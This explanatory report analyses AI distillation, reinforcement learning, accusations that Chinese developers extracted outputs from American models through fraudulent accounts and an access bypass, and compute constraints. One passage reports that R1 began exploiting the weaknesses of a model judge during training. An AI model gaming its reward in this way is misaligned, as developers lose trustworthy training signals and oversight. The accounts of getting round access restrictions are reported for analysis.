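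Ettinger and colleagues claim only that Olmo 3 narrowed the gap with the best open models of its size, whereas Epoch AI reads the result as Olmo 3 outperforming them. Distillation accounts for only part of the sixfold saving in compute, because Ettinger and colleagues also chose their pretraining text with great care, so Epoch AI treats the figure as an upper bound. Some of the saving also reflects lower capability. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares the smaller Olmo 3 and Qwen models before any post-training. Olmo 3 had used less than a sixth of Qwen's compute, and it scored 55 against Qwen's 67 in mathematics and 31 against 46 in programming.

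Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation lets a developer match broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. On the MATH benchmark alone, it found savings of several orders of magnitude.

### Why small students lose breadth

The saving from distillation is the compute an ordinary model needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the distilled model needed. In 2024 ordinary models of every size did badly at AIME because nobody had trained them to reason at length. GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and solved 9 per cent of the problems. Any reasoning model looks far more efficient by comparison, but the ratio mostly reflects a technique that GPT-4o lacked and that compute-rich developers can also use.

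Reasoning also takes much less information to learn than facts do. A few billion tokens are enough to teach a model to work in steps, check its results and start again when something goes wrong. Facts take up room in the weights, and smaller models have less room. Ettinger and colleagues tested models distilled from R1 on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts. The 7-billion-weight model got 13 per cent right and the 32-billion-weight model got 27 per cent, although both had learned from the same examples. AIME requires little knowledge and GPQA requires more, and the small models' scores fall off accordingly.

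Distilled models can lose breadth for reasons other than size. Ettinger and colleagues compared Qwen 3 8B with OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B, which Nvidia had distilled for mathematics, science and programming. Nvidia's model won by 73 to 68 on the 2025 AIME, but it scored 22 to Qwen's 85 on logic puzzles and 43 to 87 on following precise instructions. Since the two models are nearly the same size, the likely reason is that Nvidia's training examples covered little beyond those three subjects.

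A developer that wants to match the teacher on every test has to spend enough to match it on the most demanding one. The saving across a broad set of tests is therefore close to the smallest saving on any single test, so it is several-fold even when the saving measured on one test is a thousandfold.

Every success in this list also started from a strong pretrained model. The first 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, and pretraining and the stages closest to it took up 47 of those days. Distillation shortens the other nine days, and any research that preceded them, much more than it shortens the 47.

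### Learning from one's own attempts

Imitation also leaves out something that the best models need, which is practice. In the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used, the model makes 16 attempts at a question, and each attempt gets a reward r, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes how much better each attempt was than the group:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

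Each attempt's score, A, is its reward minus the mean reward for all attempts at the question, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an A of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

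A model has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning can improve it. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the company had to move to larger ones. Distilled examples are useful because they help a model reach its first successes. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that this is their main purpose and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. A model can also reach its first successes without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor, without any worked examples, and its score on AIME rose from 16 to 78 per cent.

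Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for the student's own because they don't show which of the student's habits lead to mistakes. After Olmo 3's first stage of training, further training on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B made it worse. After a short stage of comparing better and worse answers, reinforcement learning raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 71 to 78 and on a test of following unusual instructions from 34 to 68. Interconnects points out that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid that computation by buying a rival's text.

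The student models distilled from R1 did well without reinforcement learning, but they were copying a fixed skill from a better model, and all four Qwen students scored below it on all three tests. DeepSeek deliberately left out reinforcement learning and thought that adding it could improve the students substantially. Reinforcement learning becomes necessary when a developer wants a student to match its teacher in every area or surpass it.

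A teacher can take part in this practice as a grader. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a report is well argued, so a developer can have a strong model mark each attempt against a list of criteria. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using its model Claude in this way. The grader has to mark every attempt during training, and there can be millions of them. R1-Zero's training had 5.3 million, with 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps. Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive for this and that graders are too unreliable to bring a large improvement. When DeepSeek trained R1 for a long time with a model judging its helpfulness, R1 began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 steps.

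| What the student learns from | What the teacher must supply | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probabilities | Probabilities for many possible tokens at each position | The owner, or anyone with the weights |
| Written answers | Text, preferably with the reasoning | Any customer for the answers; the reasoning only if the developer shows it |
| Marks for its own attempts | A verdict on each attempt, millions of times | Any customer, at a high price |
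| Its own attempts, checked by a program | Nothing | Anyone with the tasks, the checker and enough compute |

Lambert's review is more recent than Epoch AI's estimate but gives no updated figure. Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now contributes a larger share of a model's final performance than it did in 2025. The exception is a field new to a developer, such as research-level physics, where a first set of answers from a frontier model can be very useful. Lambert and Millidge both work for organisations that distil from other developers' models, so they have direct experience of distillation and a stake in the question.

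### Open datasets

DeepSeek published R1's weights but not the 800,000 examples. Others could still use R1 to write new ones. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of academics and small companies did this, starting with a set of 17,000 examples. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained on that set solved 14 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems. The project's third large dataset, with 1.2 million examples, came out in June 2025, about five months after R1. A model of the same size trained on it solved 69 per cent, and averaged 12.4 points higher over 12 tests than DeepSeek's own student of that size, which was trained on the unpublished examples.

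Replacing it took over 1,000 experiments, and many of the results were unexpected. Choosing good questions and having the teacher answer each one up to 16 times helped significantly, but filtering out wrong answers did not. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the tests. So a company that withholds its best model may not prevent much distillation if a weaker model that anyone can download is just as good a teacher.

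Guha and colleagues published the OpenThoughts dataset, which others could then build on for free. Mathematics problems from OpenThoughts make up about a third of the examples in Olmo 3's first post-training stage.

The public is further behind on agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, observe that DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 model with more than 50 pages on its design and training, but only two paragraphs on the data. They tried 95 sources of tasks. On one test of repairing faults in real programs, the best source produced a score of 32 per cent and the worst zero. Their final dataset of 100,000 examples raised a Qwen model's average score over seven agent tests from 23 to 45 per cent.

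In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia released 207,489 records of agents working on programming tasks. They used open-weight models from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Alibaba as teachers. In both projects, having a capable model whose work could be recorded mattered more than DeepSeek's silence about its data.

### Bought data and the Mercor breach

Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor create other datasets by paying mathematicians, doctors, financial analysts and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge puts the companies' combined earnings in the billions of dollars. In Millidge's description, Western laboratories are distilling from humans, while Chinese laboratories distil from Western models and each other because it is far cheaper.

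Developers also need training environments, each consisting of a set of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a checker that decides whether the model has succeeded. For part of R1's training data, DeepSeek took 7,655 problems from two programming competition sites. The original tests weren't public, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test cases. An environment for accounting or drug design takes more work, since someone has to specify what a good result is and make sure the model can't get the reward by cheating. Environments are files, so a supplier could sell the same one to several developers, or a customer could leak it.

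In 2026 Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, suffered a data breach. A breach at such a supplier can matter more for diffusion than one at a single laboratory, because a thief might obtain material that several competing developers had paid for. How much capability would spread depends on which files the thief took. A rival could immediately add finished solutions to its own training data, and this would be hard to prove from the resulting model. Even without training on the task descriptions and marking criteria, a rival could learn from them which skills the leading developers consider worth buying. Theft of the experts' personal details would seriously harm them but would not help anyone build a model.

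### How long a dataset stays scarce

Ordinary pretraining text is plentiful. The Allen Institute gives away 9 trillion cleaned tokens of it. Worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems were scarce for a few months in early 2025, until open models could generate them in any quantity.

Expert answers in a specialised field are expensive because an hour of a surgeon's time, for example, can go to only one buyer, even though many developers can use the resulting text. The first developer to buy such answers has an advantage until it sells a model trained on them. Competitors can then start to collect similar answers from the model at a much lower price, although the developer can delay them by hiding the model's reasoning. A competitor can also hire its own experts, and Millidge sees no reason why China could not provide data of the same quality.

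Training environments are harder to copy through distillation, because a model's answers don't contain the tasks it was trained on or the checker that graded its attempts. Lambert reports that good questions, especially ones with a suitable environment, are now often harder to find than good answers. According to Millidge, the difficulty is making environments varied, accurate and resistant to cheating.

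Environments also become less useful as a model improves. When the model gets all 16 attempts at a task right, the rewards are equal again, so by the formula for A it learns nothing more from that task. A leader therefore has to keep paying for harder environments. If the old ones leak, they are still useful to a follower whose model fails at them some of the time.

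## How much distillation explains the progress of Chinese labs

China's AI developers are the biggest real case of followers trying to catch a leader with far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI) combined. Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the best American ones. American security agencies attribute this mainly to distillation. If they are right, a follower can make up for a shortage of chips by training on a rival model's answers, and scarce compute slows diffusion much less than the argument in premises implies. Otherwise, Chinese developers must be keeping up by other means, such as better research or more chips than outsiders can see.

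### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese developers had got round this restriction by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Through these accounts they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service, according to the report.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic | Tokens, if each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 |
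|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, marks for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 130–325 billion |

The range of tokens per exchange is a guess by Nathan Lambert in Interconnects.

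Anthropic was highly confident about who was responsible, and traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data for a model it had not yet released. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which it probably would not have done if the data had been worthless. But this does not show how much the data improved MiniMax's model, and Anthropic offered no measurement to support its claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction.

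According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

The US government made the strongest claim in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of running such campaigns. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not just a supplement to it. They write that it made development much faster and cheaper,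 but they don't estimate how much time or money it saved.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and told the reporter it was withholding further details for security reasons. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. The number of prompts is about a tenth of the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, the smallest of Anthropic's three cases.

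### The agencies' list of models

The advisory lists the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The dates don't fit, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and at least eight of the twelve listed models came out after that. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. Three models came out too late even for the period the agencies give: GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

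DeepSeek published an improved R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 for the rest of the year, so the agencies may have merged evidence about several versions under two names. If so, the list could be broadly right about DeepSeek's later models, and the stated period would be too short. But the list still can't explain the original R1, the model that first made people ask how a company with so little compute had come so close to OpenAI.

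Of the models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly existed before R1. Neither was a reasoning model, and GPT-4o was far worse than R1 at competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1 would be a better candidate for R1's teacher, but it isn't on the list. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of taking o1-style hidden reasoning from its service. The success of R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples, also suggests that R1 didn't need a foreign teacher for this kind of problem.

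The list for Moonshot also has odd entries. It includes GPT-3, which was long obsolete, and GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have used without bypassing any access limit because OpenAI lets anyone download its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar conduct from their own records, so none of this makes the basic accusation false. But the agencies published no other evidence for their judgement of how much distillation mattered, and the oddities are a reason not to rely on it.

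### How little the volume reveals

DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. Yet DeepSeek accounts for less than one per cent of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted, while MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths. If Claude's answers were the main source of Chinese progress, the developers that collected the most should have the best models. The amount DeepSeek collected may also not have been unusual for the industry. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

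Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model and suspected that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing. The other two companies' exchanges could together have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. By comparison, the first post-training stage of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion. Lambert still did not consider the data crucial to what the Chinese companies could do.

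These comparisons are weaker than they look. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's skill in mathematics to small models, and 150,000 good examples might be enough for a narrow skill. But a developer can also collect hundreds of billions of tokens and gain little from them. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher model's answers, for reasons nobody fully understands.

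Helen Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, gave a more cautious assessment in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and she thought distillation gave them a real boost. But she considered it unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly, and said public information did not show how large its role was. She rated several other factors as at least as important, including the originality of Chinese researchers.

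Toner also described other ways ideas and data leave American companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a Google employee who had taken large numbers of files, many about the company's AI chips. So even if distillation contributes little, other kinds of copying, most of it legal, such as reading published papers, may still explain a good deal of Chinese developers' progress.

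### Does reinforcement learning reduce the effect or multiply it?

Millidge agrees with Lambert that the growth of reinforcement learning makes distillation less important, and doubts that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would slow them down much. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because the head start from distillation grows with every round of training. A model that starts with good worked examples can solve more of the practice problems, so it learns from harder ones and develops better strategies. Its developer can then use the improved model's solutions to train the next one.

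They disagree about how much a model's starting point matters after long practice, and DeepSeek's results contain evidence for both sides. R1-Zero came within two points of R1 on AIME, which suggests that a large, strong model soon makes up for a poor start. But a much smaller Qwen model that DeepSeek trained in a similar way stayed far behind a version of the same model trained on R1's solutions.

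Leading Chinese developers now train models even larger than R1, so R1-Zero is the closer comparison. But the R1-Zero result comes from mathematics, where a program can check every answer and a strong model will get some right by itself. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and MiniMax were mainly interested in agents, whose tasks are longer and whose first successes are harder to get. Distilled examples should help most there. In a July 2026 podcast (Lambert and Brand, *Open models recap*), Lambert guessed that a Chinese company could gain a few months in a specific field by using answers from American models to get started.

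Distillation also gives a developer extra compute, because the seller's chips produce the answers it buys. This benefit has little to do with the teacher model's skill. Interconnects describes buying answers as one of the few ways a company with money but no access to chips can get more compute. Part of what looks like copied knowledge is therefore rented computation, some of which the developer could have obtained by running an open-weight model on rented machines.

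### Kimi K3

The dispute became much more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot has only about 300 employees. K3 is open-weight and has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier.

Early assessments collected in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to …* put K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8 but below the best American models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thought it matched the best public models of early 2026 at programming. K3 was not especially cheap to run, at an average of $0.94 per task in measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8.

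Florian Brand, a researcher at the American company Prime Intellect, used K3 for daily work and rated it about as good as GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Its code was simpler and more readable than code from OpenAI's models, but it missed unusual cases that theirs caught. K3 came first on one ranking of how well models build the visible parts of websites.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. The agencies also wrote in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

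Moonshot's supporters mainly argued that the company had too little time to distill Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 had become public on 1 July. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce made the same argument in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored the very short interval between the releases.

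The two-week interval rules out one version of the accusation, that K3 gained capabilities from Fable 5 during pretraining. Nobody could pretrain a model of K3's size that quickly. Pretraining and the stages closest to it took 47 days for Olmo 3, which has about a ninetieth as many weights.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Lambert observes that Chinese developers have usually released a model within about a week of finishing its reinforcement learning, so Moonshot could have been adding material to K3 until early July. MiniMax switched to a new Claude within a day, which shows how fast a company can start collecting worked examples. But developers normally train on these examples before the main reinforcement learning, and Moonshot would have had only days to gather them, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. If Fable 5 first became available on 1 July, its contribution to K3 was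 probably small.

That date is uncertain, however, and may be the day Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after withdrawing it in June. A few more weeks of access would make a substantial contribution to post-training much more plausible. The time constraint also doesn't apply to older models. The agencies allege that Moonshot had been distilling several versions of Claude and GPT since at least mid-2025, which would have left plenty of time. The campaign that OpenAI reported peaked more than a week after K3's launch, so most of that data must have been meant for a later model.

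Both sides also drew conclusions from K3's quality. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought that distillation alone could not explain K3's results. 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in China's state science newspaper, compared distillation to copying homework, which never produces top marks. The comparison fails because a distilled model sometimes outperforms the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that one of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet models was once better than the larger Opus, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A model could therefore rank first through heavy distillation followed by good reinforcement learning. Bakker's more modest point, that Moonshot must have done a lot of good work itself, is much harder to dispute.

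The head of Moonshot's enterprise business denied that K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to the company's new architecture, in an interview reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026). Moonshot claims that structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into capability. The executive also said that a new training algorithm lets the company get as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would otherwise get from 40 trillion. These figures come from Moonshot, but it published some of the underlying methods months before K3 appeared, so other developers can test those methods.

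More compute is another possible explanation. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. American officials tend to make the two accusations together, but the more chips Moonshot had, the less distillation is needed to explain K3. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese developers have considerably more compute than they did for their previous generation of models, through chips abroad, smuggling and domestic production. Chinese developers also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves a larger share of their chips free for research and training.

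American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines based the architecture of its model Inkling largely on DeepSeek-V3 and began its post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Asia Times. This supports the Commerce Ministry's complaint about a double standard, although Thinking Machines used a model whose weights anyone could download. Even though Inkling had a capable teacher and a published architecture to start from, Lambert described its scores as decent but short of the frontier.

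### Three routes for a developer with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, three months before K3, Epoch AI asked how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could compete, and found three routes. The developer can invent better methods faster than the leader, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

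Epoch AI doubts that developers behind the leaders have an advantage in inventing new methods, because leading companies can test more ideas and pay more for the people who have them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjustment for the cost of living. A developer with little compute does have more reason to economise, and it can take more risks on new methods because it loses less when a run fails.

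Reproduction helps both sides, since the leader can read the follower's papers and study its open models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would meanwhile keep making progress.

Of the three, distillation most favours the follower, which gets answers from a better model than it could have built. Epoch AI estimates that distillation gives a several-fold saving, but less than tenfold, based partly on OpenAI's small models. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people who compared their answers preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. This comparison may overstate the small model's ability, since it does considerably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

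The formula for effective compute shows what such a saving could and couldn't do. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower 1, and distillation makes the follower's compute go four times as far:

remaining gap = 10 / (1 × 4) = 2.5

Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold efficiency gain for K3 over K2, which happens to equal the remaining gap. That gain would close the gap completely if American developers had found no improvements of their own in the year between the two models. They certainly found some, so a follower in this position would get close to the frontier without quite reaching it. Early assessments placed K3 roughly there, but the match proves little, because a smaller saving from distillation combined with more chips would have put Moonshot in the same place.

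Epoch AI calls its estimate tentative, and it assumes that the leader keeps selling access to its best models. Brand expects the strongest models to become less accessible, as has already happened with some that are good at hacking or biology. A follower would then have to distill weaker models, which would save it less.

### An experiment that would measure the contribution

Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows enough to say whether distillation substantially improves models near the frontier or mostly benefits smaller ones. In the podcast, Brand described the missing comparison, which would keep the pretraining and the training recipe the same and change only the model that wrote the examples.

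A researcher could start with three copies of one large pretrained model. They would train the first on answers from the newest closed American model, the second on answers from an open-weight model two generations older, and the third on its own successful attempts. All three would get the same questions and the same number of tokens, followed by the same amount of reinforcement learning. The researcher would then test them on a wide range of tasks, including new ones that could not have been in either teacher model's training data.

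The difference between the first two copies would show what access to the American frontier adds. The difference between the second and third would show what distillation adds when the teacher is free for anyone to download. To express the first difference as compute, the researcher would repeat the second copy's training with more and more compute until it matched the first:

saving = total compute the second copy needs to match the first / total compute the first copy used

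Both totals must include pretraining, or the result will be as misleading as Lenovo's 2,000-fold saving. A result of 3 or 4 would support Epoch AI's guess. If the second copy needed only a tenth more compute, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development would be very hard to defend. The researcher should also repeat the experiment with several model sizes, since small student models seem to depend on their teachers more than large ones do.

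Lambert is unsure whether training Olmo on the hidden reasoning of Claude or Gemini would make it any smarter, even if he had unlimited access to that reasoning. Brand doubts that a Chinese company will ever publish such a test, because it would have to reveal what it had taken and how. Anthropic and OpenAI could run the test on their own models, since they can read all of the reasoning and train copies on it without breaking anyone's terms of service. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities, and the center could ask the two companies for this test.

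American companies' efforts to block distillation may still provide a cruder test. OpenAI says it completely shut down the July campaign and fixed the flaw that allowed it, and other companies are tightening their controls. If these efforts succeed, Chinese models should fall further behind if the agencies are right, whereas Lambert and Millidge would expect little change. The result will be hard to interpret because China's chip supply is changing at the same time and its developers can still learn from one another's models.

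## What compute limits: training, experiments and running a model

A follower that makes its compute go four times as far by distilling a rival's model still needs chips. According to premise 3, these are hard to get because compute is costly, slow to build and impossible to copy. That is true of the chips themselves, but less true of access to them, because a developer can rent chips by the hour.

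### Why chips are hard to copy

An AI chip combines silicon dies that do the arithmetic with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Few companies can make either part. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes most of the chips in data centres.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of on-paper speed relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output by this measure is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

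Huawei has two main problems. Its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines because of US export controls, and it fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. Larger dies would make up for some of this, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

share of usable dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

At an illustrative rate of one defect per 5 cm², 26 per cent of 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of 400 mm² dies. Huawei cut its dies from roughly 665 mm² to roughly 400 mm² between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks the higher share of working dies was the likely reason.

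Memory is the bigger problem for now. Of the 1.5 million chips, half use a slower kind of memory, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

A developer that has chips still needs a building and a power supply. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e, 170 megawatts of power for its computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Even though Huawei makes its own chips, it would spend more than a year and almost $7 billion adding those 60,000 H100e. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according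 to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that continues, quarterly sales of computing power will quadruple in the time a follower takes to build a cluster, assuming that takes 18 months.

### Three uses for the same chips

The final training run is the best-known use. Its length depends on the number of chips:

time = operations / (chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 120 days at the Horinger site, assuming each H100e can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 30 per cent of that in practice. It would take about 8 days at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity, so in 120 days it could train a model that needed about 14 times as many operations. A shortage of compute for the final run therefore limits how large a model a developer can train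 in a reasonable time.

According to Epoch AI, AI laboratories spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can test a tenth as many ideas, or test the same number at a much smaller scale. It then risks missing methods that help only in large models, and it takes longer to find out which of its rivals' published methods work.

A shortage of inference compute limits how many people can use a model, but doesn't make the model less capable. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it released K3 because it had too little compute, according to Huxiu's *英伟达叫停东南亚四国服务器发货* (2026). Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that a small, skilled lab can reduce the compute it needs to make a frontier model even if it can't afford to serve one.

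This shortage may speed up diffusion, because a company that can't run its model for customers worldwide loses less by publishing the weights. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised that the Chinese government lets companies give away such powerful models. He attributes this mostly to the government's failure to see the risks, and the rest to the companies' lack of capacity to serve customers themselves. Ball gives no measurements to support this judgement, and his employer competes with these models.

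However, having few customers leaves China's six leading AI companies with less money for the next cluster. They earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### The "secret sauce" study

The most thorough attempt to measure how much of a model's performance comes from compute is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, estimated its training compute as 6 × weights × tokens, and fitted this equation:

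ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(c) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and c is the model's training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 55. The term δ_t is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν_j, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models from one developer. The term ε captures whatever is specific to a single model.

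The estimate for β_c was 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69. The other terms can be converted into compute as well:

equivalent compute factor = 10^(δ_t / β_c)

Shared progress between the first and last periods came to 0.69, so a developer in late 2024 could match a given score with about 7.5 times less compute than in early 2023 (10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5). Differences between developers were larger. The most efficient got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Among models from the same developer, the one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

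At the frontier, these factors mattered less than the growth in compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 per cent, and the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 per cent. GPT-4.5 was trained with about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
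| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, it explains only about a third of the differences in score, and nearly half of the differences are specific to individual models.

The frontier figure is less secure than it looks. Developers don't publish the size of their largest closed models, so the data include estimates for 16 models, GPT-4.5 among them, from a website called LifeArchitect.AI. If GPT-4.5 really took a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. The researchers repeated the analysis without these models, which made DeepSeek V3 the best of the last period. Compute then contributed 1.5 to a gain of about 1.8. (They print a total of 2.5 here too,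 but the two scores imply 1.8.)

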